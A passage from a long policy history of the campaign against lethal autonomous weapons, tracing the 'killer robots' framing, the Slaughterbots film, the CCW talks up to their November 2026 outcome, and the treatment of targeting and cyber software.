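Part of the change came from real machines, which charities could now point to instead of films when they raised the subject of autonomous weapons. Drone strikes had made deaths from unmanned aircraft a public issue, and the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare in 2011. Military research was also easy to see. Altmann and colleagues noted that autonomous weapons had appeared in the published plans of all the US armed forces since the early 2000s, and in July 2012 the US Navy displayed the X-47B, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft, at a base in Maryland.

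Well-connected organisations then took up the issue quickly. Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to ask how autonomous weapons related to the laws of war. Article 36, the London organisation that Moyes helped to run, called for a ban in March. Representatives of seven groups met in New York on 19 October and agreed to form a coalition. One month later, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report of about 50 pages. *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of the laws of war and would remove other safeguards for civilians, such as a soldier's compassion. It added that the law would deter less because it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable. Within three days, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first government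 policy on the subject.

The report also narrowed the issue. On the day it came out, Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with drones and raised many different objections, from poor aim to the risk of more frequent wars. Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons by whether a person is "in the loop" and orders each attack, "on the loop" and able to stop the machine, or "out of the loop" altogether. It concentrated on machines with nobody in the loop and on the danger to civilians, which Carpenter thought was the objection most likely to persuade humanitarian lawyers and armed forces.

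A reader named Mark objected in the comments that this was a weak foundation, because the case for a ban would collapse if machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians. He thought the campaign should oppose a wider threat to humanity, including automated systems that were too complex for people to understand and might start a war on their own. Carpenter answered that campaigners often use only the part of an argument most likely to move their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate required it to work with human rights and humanitarian law.

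The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London on 23 April 2013, the day after 60 people from 33 organisations met there to plan it. It demanded a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Several of its members had helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and a 1995 ban on blinding lasers had shown that states could outlaw a weapon before armies used it. The coalition warned in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) of harm to civilians, of an arms race, and that leaders might start wars more readily if they risked fewer soldiers.

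The results came fast by diplomatic standards. A UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria in May, and in November the states of the CCW agreed to begin talks. In *Our first year of campaigning*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots claimed much of the credit, saying that no government had expressed any concern a year earlier. The piece ended with an appeal for donations, which gave the campaign a reason to overstate its role. Another UN investigator, Philip Alston, had already called for urgent consideration of military robots in 2010, and the US directive gave other governments a separate reason to form a view. Still, the subject reached a diplomatic agenda only 13 months after disarmament groups agreed to form a coalition, whereas scientists had spent five years trying to interest those groups.

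### What the name won and what it cost

Carpenter found that journalists were already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to explain military robotics in 2007, before the campaign was in the news. Campaigners therefore expected film comparisons whatever they called themselves, and Carpenter describes the name "killer robots" as a response to this problem. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared using the name to advice from *Game of Thrones* about wearing an insult as armour. Campaigners who mentioned science fiction at the start could then move on to real weapons. Ordinary people also understood the name at once, which was probably not true of "fully autonomous weapons", the term campaigners used with governments and military lawyers.

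Journalists liked the name "killer robots" and used it with the imagery that campaigners were trying to escape. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012) opened with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people", although its photograph showed the Navy's X-47B drone. When diplomats held their first meeting on the weapons in May 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Writers sympathetic to the campaign told Carpenter they were dismayed by what editors had done to their articles.

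The coalition tried to soften the effect. Its logo combined gears with crosshairs, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, said that its first press release had already ruled out the Terminator and that the "silly headlines" showed the media had yet to grow up. Carpenter concluded that, apart from its name, the campaign generally avoided film comparisons. That may be a little generous, because campaigners were willing to borrow from a film when it suited them. Carpenter's own 2016 study cites two pieces by Wareham from 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on the Human Rights Watch website.

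Campaigners' early fear of ridicule was reasonable, because their opponents found the films useful too. At the 2014 meeting, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. The references came from people who wanted to portray the campaign as hype. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defended autonomous weapons, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos". The legal expert Nils Melzer began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*, then promised to be objective.

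Nobody has measured how much coverage the name "killer robots" brought, and Sharkey had attracted headlines without a campaign. The name probably helped journalists more than it changed minds, since survey experiments on the label found little effect on opinion. Its main drawback was that governments that disliked the proposed treaty could easily use it to avoid the argument.

### Leaving Skynet out

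Peter Asaro, an ICRAC co-founder who became one of the campaign's spokespeople, has said that campaigners deliberately avoided the "Skynet" question of whether machines might become intelligent enough to turn on people, and focused on weapons they expected within five to ten years. He repeated that forecast in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He said there that people tend to picture the Terminator, but that he meant software that uses sensors such as radar or video cameras to identify a target and then fires at it.

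This decision is directly relevant to the charge against the robot image, because campaigners who wanted to be rid of the robots in *The Terminator* also excluded Skynet, the film's software, which has no body.

Documents from the time support Asaro. In *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, published in the *Guardian* in December 2012, Sharkey (2012) wrote that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet" in *Losing Humanity*. At the launch he said that killer robots were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons. Because he made both statements so early, they were not later revisions of the campaign's history. They show that campaigners disowned Skynet in public, but not that they had once considered taking up the question.

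The campaign's forecast of when the weapons would arrive is harder to confirm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who joined in 2013, remembers that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates expected them in 20 to 30 years, which puzzled him because his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. The campaign evidently had no single timetable, but its members agreed that the weapons would be simple compared with Skynet and would grow out of existing military programmes.

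Apart from the risk of ridicule, campaigners had reason to avoid Skynet because their legal case depended on what machines could not do. A robot that mistakes a child with a toy gun for a soldier is dangerous because it understands too little, while Skynet is dangerous because it can outwit the people who built it. Different machines could pose each danger, but it would have been hard to explain both to diplomats in a short speech.

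These events can support the view that the robot image drew attention to machines with bodies, or the opposite view that the fear of sounding like science fiction pushed the question of software out of the discussion.

Campaigners chose which weapons to oppose according to who decides to kill, and a physical body alone did not make a machine a target. Armed drones already had, in the words of World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, "widespread resonance in the public eye", yet the campaign left remote-controlled drones alone and took on weapons that hardly anyone had heard of. If the robot image had drawn campaigners to machines with bodies, they should have gone after the ones people could most easily see and fear. They also did not oppose missile-defence systems, which can pick targets by themselves, because these fire at missiles and not at people. Most of the coalition's leading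 members specialised in weapons or peace. They would have looked for a weapon to ban even without films about robots, and the films seem to have kept some of them away.

The coalition's need for one clear demand that humanitarian lawyers could support explains what it dropped between 2010 and 2013 better than fear of sounding like science fiction does. The Berlin statement of 2010, which Asaro and Sharkey both signed, ends with a note on "the nightmare, so often foretold" in which people lose control of war to an armed, autonomous technology. This is close to Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, but without the malice. The launch announcement of 2013 has no such passage, which is some evidence that campaigners wanted to avoid science fiction. But it also leaves out the earlier demand for limits on the range and payload of remote-controlled drones, which would not have sounded like science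 fiction to anyone.

The campaign left out more ordinary software, and fear of ridicule cannot explain why, since a program that screens job applicants sounds nothing like a film. Such a program fell outside the work of a disarmament coalition. A program that recommends targets was much closer to that work, but a person still made the final decision, which was what the campaign was asking for. Asaro did connect weapons to civilian software, arguing in the Carnegie Council interview that if people cannot agree to keep machines from choosing who dies, they will struggle to set limits on algorithms that decide about jobs, homes and schools. The campaign later developed this idea.

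Asaro's account is therefore good evidence that campaigners set one software question aside and that the film influenced that decision. It is much weaker evidence that the decision delayed rules on highly capable software. That would require that the coalition would otherwise have taken up the subject and that governments would have listened, and in 2013 it was hard to interest governments even in armed drones.

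### AI researchers and "Slaughterbots"

Russell was one of the few early campaigners who worked in mainstream AI research, and he had also spent more than a decade on verification for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes how he became involved in the campaign. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a campaign against killer robots. The request confused him because he knew the organisation for investigating atrocities committed by humans. He replied that computer scientists might begin with a code of conduct, and the rule he gave as an example was about software and did not mention robots: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

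In 2015 Russell explained autonomy to the diplomats in Geneva by comparing a weapon to a chess program. The programmers write the program and start it, but they don't choose the moves, and the game soon reaches positions that no one has seen before. A weapon can be autonomous in the same sense without consciousness or evil intent, if it selects targets from camera images that the person who launched it could not have foreseen.

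Russell also came to believe that the emphasis on accidental killing of civilians, which *Losing Humanity* had done much to establish, was a strategic mistake. Armed forces could answer it by promising better accuracy, and he thought it distracted both sides from a larger danger. An AI-controlled weapon could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since none would need an operator, one person could release them all. Russell called these cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction and hoped the argument would appeal to governments' self-interest. The argument made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

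The danger in this argument comes from both the machine's body and its software. Small drones are cheap, but a million of them would ordinarily need a great many pilots, and software removes that need. The researchers who took up the cause worked on software and could hardly have overlooked its role, but their audience may have.

In July 2015 Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute hosted it, and 4,667 AI researchers eventually signed, along with nearly 27,000 other people. Newspapers around the world covered it, and the *Financial Times* supported a ban. The letter gave the campaign the backing of almost the entire leadership of the field, which it had lacked when journalists were making fun of Sharkey. Autonomous weapons became harder to dismiss as science fiction because the people who could build them said they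 were feasible.

The same institute had already drawn attention to AI in general. In January 2015, after its conference in Puerto Rico, scientists and engineers signed a letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An attached document set out research questions, several of them about autonomous weapons, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to support the work. The letter on weapons came six months later, so at least for this group, concern about weapons did not come first and prevent concern about other AI. It is unclear from the dates whether the weapons letter drew press attention away from the wider subject.

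Russell found that public discussion kept returning to the Terminator. He thought the robot made people believe that autonomous weapons were science fiction, while Skynet made them believe that the problem was a computer network that becomes conscious, hates humans and tries to kill everyone. In response, he made the film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the effects company Space Digital and funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an arms manufacturer presents a tiny drone to an audience, and unknown attackers then use such drones against targets that include the US Congress and university students. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales presentation was real.

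The film had millions of views, and Russell's impression, not based on a count, was that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. If he is right, campaigners changed the picture by supplying a better one, after years of asking journalists to drop the old one with little success. A small drone is a more accurate image of an autonomous weapon than a metal skeleton, but it is still a machine with a body, so it is no better as an image of software that never leaves a server. Russell also dismissed the idea of a conscious, malicious Skynet, but that did not address the Future of Life Institute's own worry about a superhuman system with the wrong goals, which could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious.

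*Slaughterbots* premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017. After Russell's presentation there, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, a drone whose current version is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. A 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

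## What the UN weapons talks cover and which software they leave out

The Group of Governmental Experts first met in the week *Slaughterbots* premiered, and nine years later its work is still unfinished. The group deals with autonomous weapons, which mostly leaves out programs that recommend targets to an officer and malicious code that spreads through a computer network. If the robot image led governments to regulate machines and overlook software, the group's talks in Geneva are a likely place to find the evidence.

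### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW limits weapons that cause needless suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its main text holds general rules, and five protocols deal with particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. All five concern physical objects. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

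Progress has been slow. According to a timeline from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the formal group began work in 2017. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days but produced no substantive report. Delegations could not agree on a goal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists their proposals, which ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

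In 2023 states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty, a political declaration or something in between, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without changing their position. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted what delegates called the rolling text and revised it over three years. More than 70 states eventually accepted it as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half the membership.

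The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after many cuts to the text. In March, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations kept deleting paragraphs, the peace organisation WILPF reported. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating.

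### The outcome of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that a large majority of states wanted binding rules. One proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

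The proposal was dropped in the search for consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how it was weakened, though Løvold supports a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Later it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen in the closed meeting was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

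States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, told the news agency AFP that the work should settle which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under conditions (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision "watered-down".

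One headline thus described countries opening a path to a pact, and another described two great powers blocking it. Both headlines are defensible. The talks did not collapse, but no state has promised to accept binding rules, and Russia and the United States can each veto them when the two years end.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 of the September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, though diplomats prefer the word "characterizes" while nothing is final. The table compares the paragraph's wording with that of an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

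| Part of the definition | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
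| Effect | Nothing in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Both versions require a weapon, but neither mentions a robot, a vehicle or a body of any kind. A gun bolted to a ship's deck could qualify as easily as a drone. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft on its own.

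The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" could matter a great deal for software. Under the older wording, as the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without the data. But many armies connect sensors, analysis programs and launchers in networks, where the sensor that finds the target and the program that checks it may change from day to day. Because these components operate together, the new wording might cover each of them for as long as it takes part in an attack.

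In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this and thinks the word "capable" widens the definition further, because it could cover a program that is merely able to contribute to an attack. States might then have to examine such programs under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons and methods of war. It isn't clear that states intended this.

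The chair settled one doubt about capability in the last days of the session. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a system's purpose and primary function do not affect whether it meets the definition. Delegations had proposed wording about purpose or primary function, but the group had not adopted it. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by describing it as something else.

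The main sentence came to mention loss of life after a long argument over the word "lethal", which had been in the group's mandate from the start. In the debate of 31 August, South Korea wanted the sentence to mention lethal force (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Panama answered that the law of war protects people from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian property. Japan argued, in another United Nations transcript, that mentioning lethal force would not restrict the definition to systems that actually kill. The compromise again rests on capability, so a system that can kill still counts when, on a particular occasion, it only wounds someone or destroys an object.

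Delegates also struggled with how much a person must decide. If an officer sends a system to attack any tank it finds in an area, the system counts as autonomous because it chooses targets from a class the officer has described. If the officer identifies a particular formation of tanks and launches a missile at it, the missile does not count as autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last part of its flight. The chair used a formation as an example of a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", because a person would then have to determine each one. Ireland saw a loophole in both wordings. The officer's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

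The proposed rules, unlike the definition, are largely about software. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission through machine learning while in use. They should also reduce bias in data sets and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a later draft for requiring that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These requirements are closer to a quality standard for programs than to rules for robots, but they cover only programs that control a weapon.

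### The American directive

The United States has had its own definition of an autonomous weapon system since November 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. The directive defines it as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Sari (2026) points out that this always means human intervention, since the 2023 version defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

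The directive does not ban such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. A weapon that attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and normally does not need this review. This category closely resembles the exception for a "specific group of targets" that diplomats argued over in 2026.

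The 2012 directive's section on scope contains the most explicit exclusion of software in this field. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 revision keeps the exclusion in slightly different words. The same list also excludes unarmed drones, mines and unguided munitions. The directive therefore does not cover a system just because it has a body, and the cyberspace exclusion does not prove that officials think only of robots.

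President Obama signed a separate, secret directive on cyber operations in October 2012, a month before the weapons directive, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013. The exclusion therefore looks like an ordinary division of work between two sets of officials rather than an oversight.

### Three ways to attack a radar station

Suppose an army wants to disable an enemy radar station. It could send an armed drone that searches an area, identifies the station and fires without human approval. It could run a program that searches satellite images and lists likely stations, and an officer could then approve one for a pilot to bomb. Or it could release malicious code that spreads between computers until it finds the station's control software and shuts it down.

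Paragraph 25 covers the drone, because it can kill the station's crew and nobody intervenes once it is on its way. The paragraph does not cover the listing program, because the officer's approval is an intervention. But if the army connects the same program to the drone and removes the officer, the program becomes one of the components "operating together", even though its code is unchanged. Whether the text covers targeting software can thus depend entirely on what the army attaches to it.

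The malicious code is a less obvious case, since paragraph 25 has no express exclusion like the American one. Code could meet the requirement of loss of life, for example by cutting the power to a hospital. It is left out because the definition requires a weapon and the treaty deals with conventional weapons. The opening phrase of the December draft limited the definition to "the scope of the application of the CCW", though the phrase was still in square brackets because states had not agreed on it. When the chair presented the final report, he again placed the definition within the framework of the convention. A lawyer could argue that destructive code is a conventional weapon, but the convention's five protocols, which cover fragments, mines, fire, lasers and unexploded shells, would not support that argument.

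The American directive requires senior review for the drone. Its rules on design and testing apply to the listing program if the software points out targets to a weapon's operator, because it is then part of a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate program at headquarters that produces a list for officers to work through is not a weapon system. The directive expressly excludes the malicious code.

| Rule or forum | Drone that selects and fires | Program that lists targets for approval | Code that chooses its own targets |
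|---|---|---|---|
| CCW text of 2026 | Covered | Outside while a person approves the target | Outside on the usual reading |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Covered, with senior review | Covered only as part of a weapon system | Excluded |
| Existing law of war | Applies | Applies to the attack that follows | Applies in armed conflict, with disputes over what counts as an attack |
| UN talks on cyber security | Outside | Outside | Covered, with no special rule for autonomy |
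| General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | Covered if it uses AI | Covered if it uses AI | Covered if it uses AI |

Security researchers discovered a real example of such code, Stuxnet, in 2010. It spread through ordinary Windows computers and damaged physical equipment only where it found the controllers of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It used no AI, but no operator had to point it at each machine. Stuxnet was already famous when officials drew up weapons rules in 2012 and 2013, so they can hardly have left such code out because films had taught them to imagine only robots.

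### Targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The listing program is the more troubling omission, because armies already use programs like it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare such software with autonomous weapons most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They divide targeting into four phases: commanders set objectives, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase, while decision-support software can be used in all four to describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict an enemy's movements, or recommend what to do.

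An autonomous weapon that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher may fire at once, but when a decision-support program makes the same mistake, somebody has to act on it before anyone is hurt. The need for a person to act is a safeguard only if that person is able to disagree with the program. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can turn the human into a "passive approver" of the program's recommendations.

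The best-known allegations of this concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, and that the army knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

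In both accounts, Israel uses software to process intelligence for targeting. The accounts differ on how much the software decides, and outsiders cannot compare its output with the officers' decisions. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has an interest in presenting its procedures as careful.

Blanchard and Bruun write that the belligerents in the war between Russia and Ukraine use decision-support systems, without singling out either side. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Ukraine was collecting a vast store of war data to train AI models. That report supports the view that AI is becoming part of how the war is fought, but it does not show how often a program's recommendation leads to a strike.

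The evidence on the 2026 strikes on Iran is weaker still. Press reports from March 2026 mention "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Iran, the Gulf, Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The phrase could describe a program that ranks targets at headquarters or the guidance software in a missile, and the Geneva talks cover only one of the two. Until more precise accounts appear, the strikes are poor evidence for any claim about which software the talks should have covered.

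### Whether the focus on killer robots missed the software

The case against the talks doesn't depend on the worst allegations being true. Diplomats defined their subject as weapons that act without a human decision. Meanwhile, armies acquired software that leaves the decision to a person but may reduce it to a formality. A force that wants the speed of automation without treaty limits can have an officer approve what the software recommends. On this view, the killer robot image led states to guard against machines that act alone, when the likelier danger was that people would approve a machine's recommendations too quickly.

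Blanchard and Bruun lend some support to this argument's claim about attention. They write that the debate on military AI "currently focuses mostly on AWS" (autonomous weapon systems), which have long served as a "clear, prominent and dramatic" example. They credit reports from Gaza and Ukraine with drawing policymakers' interest to decision support. *Artificial intelligence and armed conflicts* adds that the media often treat AI and lethal autonomous weapons as synonyms. Before the November conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked what an agreement on the weapons would do to meet "the challenges of algorithmic warfare". But the drama need not come from film robots, since a weapon that kills without human approval would be a striking example even if *The Terminator* had never been made.

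Governments that oppose new rules reply that existing law covers the software. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. These duties are the same whether the planner used a map, a spy or a program, and an officer who approves an unlawful target remains responsible. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

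If existing law is enough for a program that recommends targets, it might also be enough for a drone that attacks them, and Russia concludes that it is. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore need another reason to leave decision support to existing law. The obvious reason is that a person still decides, but that reason is weakest where the software most influences the decision, and Blanchard and Bruun identify over-reliance on the program as the particular legal problem with decision support.

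Another reply is that a narrow subject is easier to agree on. The records of the talks make this quite persuasive. On 31 August 2026, with less than 30 hours of meetings left by South Korea's count, delegations were still debating whether "specific" should come before "group" or before "targets". Ireland said it was futile to search for a watertight definition before negotiations. Decision-support software would have been much harder to define, since armies use it for supplies, maintenance, forecasting and war games as well as for targeting. Each addition would also have given governments that dislike the effort another reason to object.

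Even supporters of strong rules seem to have accepted the narrow subject. In August, the Red Cross called the definition of autonomous weapons "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. Neither addition would have covered a program that lists targets for an officer. The Red Cross had sent the UN Secretary-General a separate submission on military AI in April 2025.

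The talks have not produced a treaty even with decision support excluded, which weakens the case for excluding it to secure agreement. After 13 years, states have a definition, a list of elements and a commitment to develop an unspecified outcome. Talks on a wider subject might have failed sooner, but scope was probably not the main obstacle, since Russia objects to binding rules of any scope.

Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support to the existing work on autonomous weapons, start a new process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice depends on political will. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process and use what they have learned about autonomous weapons, especially about how people supervise machines. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands,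 Sweden and Switzerland paid for the study, so by 2025 at least three governments wanted to know how to deal with software that the UN weapons talks left out.

### Where the excluded software went

The UN began addressing malicious code 15 years before the CCW took up autonomous weapons. Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security in 1998, and a series of expert groups followed. The latest talks, held in a working group open to all states, ended in July 2025, when states adopted a final report by consensus, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The report created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work by March 2026. According to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*, the body reports to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and continues discussion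 of how states should behave when using computer networks.

These talks deal with what one state does to another. Under a voluntary norm from 2015, for example, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The norm applies equally whether an operator breaks into a power station by hand or code finds the power station by itself. It does not address the questions that occupied the CCW group, such as how long code may run unsupervised or who must be able to switch it off. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a volume prepared for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, examines such questions, but neither the UN talks on autonomy nor those on cyber have covered autonomy in cyber operations.

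Decision-support software had no such forum. The UN first took it up in Resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, in which the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. The resolution is much broader than the CCW's work because it can cover intelligence analysis and logistics as well as weapons. It is also much weaker. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, so no single state can veto it, but the Assembly cannot oblige states to follow it. Two earlier initiatives outside the UN are not binding either: a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and the "Blueprint for action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI.

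States took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and military AI in general in 2024. Most of the software that now worries people did not exist in 2013, so 2017 might be a fairer starting point for measuring any delay. That year the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have algorithms pick out objects in drone video. The American declaration came about six years later, and the resolution about seven. During that time officials could have known that software was entering the targeting process, but states did little multilateral work on it.

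It is harder to show that the weapons talks used up time that would have gone to other subjects. The CCW group held fewer than 100 days of formal meetings between 2017 and 2026, and any state could have proposed a General Assembly resolution during that period. The same few diplomats and lawyers may have handled both subjects, so the talks could have kept them busy, but the talks also gave them practice. The Netherlands and South Korea, which led the work on the 2024 resolution and hosted the first two summits on military AI, were both active in the CCW group, and a Dutch ambassador chaired it from 2024.

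### What drew the boundary

The documents from the UN talks hardly discuss the physical form of weapons, which suggests that the robot image did not set the limits of the talks. Heyns's 2013 report, which prompted the talks, was about "lethal autonomous robotics", but when states wrote their first mandate six months later, they referred instead to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the phrase they have used ever since. By 2026 they were arguing about lethality, how closely components must work together, and which choices a person must make. The UN group has mostly stayed neutral on technology, as Blanchard and Bruun note, so a weapon need not contain AI to fall within the talks, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons.

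The treaty's remit explains quite well why the talks exclude malicious code. A body that deals with conventional weapons was unlikely to take it up, and another part of the UN had been dealing with cyber security since the 1990s. The American directive made the same division, apparently for the same reason.

The remit does less to explain why the talks left out decision-support software, since a program that selects targets for bombs is closely tied to conventional weapons. This exclusion depends on whether a person or a machine makes the decision to attack, as did the campaign's choice of weapons. The Pentagon made the same distinction, although it wanted to keep the option of building the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban. Since the two sides agreed on so little else, the distinction probably comes from how lawyers and officers already thought about responsibility for an attack, not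 from films.

States' interests clearly determined how strong the outcome would be. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, resisted binding rules, and the text grew weaker each time other states tried to win their agreement. It is less certain how much states' interests influenced the scope. Leaving out decision-support software suits any army that uses it, but the Red Cross and states that wanted a treaty defended much the same definition. The definition could still change because a sub-paragraph allows for future understandings, a point Turkey put on record before it joined the consensus.

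The robot image could still have helped make autonomous weapons the first military use of AI that diplomats discussed. Once they had chosen that subject, the mandate, the consensus rule and the habit of renewing old wording were enough to keep other software out of the talks. Campaigners have begun to challenge this limit. When Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, criticised the November decision, she listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies she said were already on the battlefield.

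## From robot ethics to European law on AI

The Geneva talks left out most software partly because they take place under a treaty on conventional weapons. Civilian lawmakers had no such limit, but the European Parliament still started with robots when its legal affairs committee took up the subject in 2015. In February 2017 Parliament asked for a law on robots. In April 2021 the European Commission instead proposed a law on AI, which it defined as a kind of software. The documents from those years show fairly clearly how the subject changed, but they are less clear about why it changed.

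### Rules for robots and rules for people

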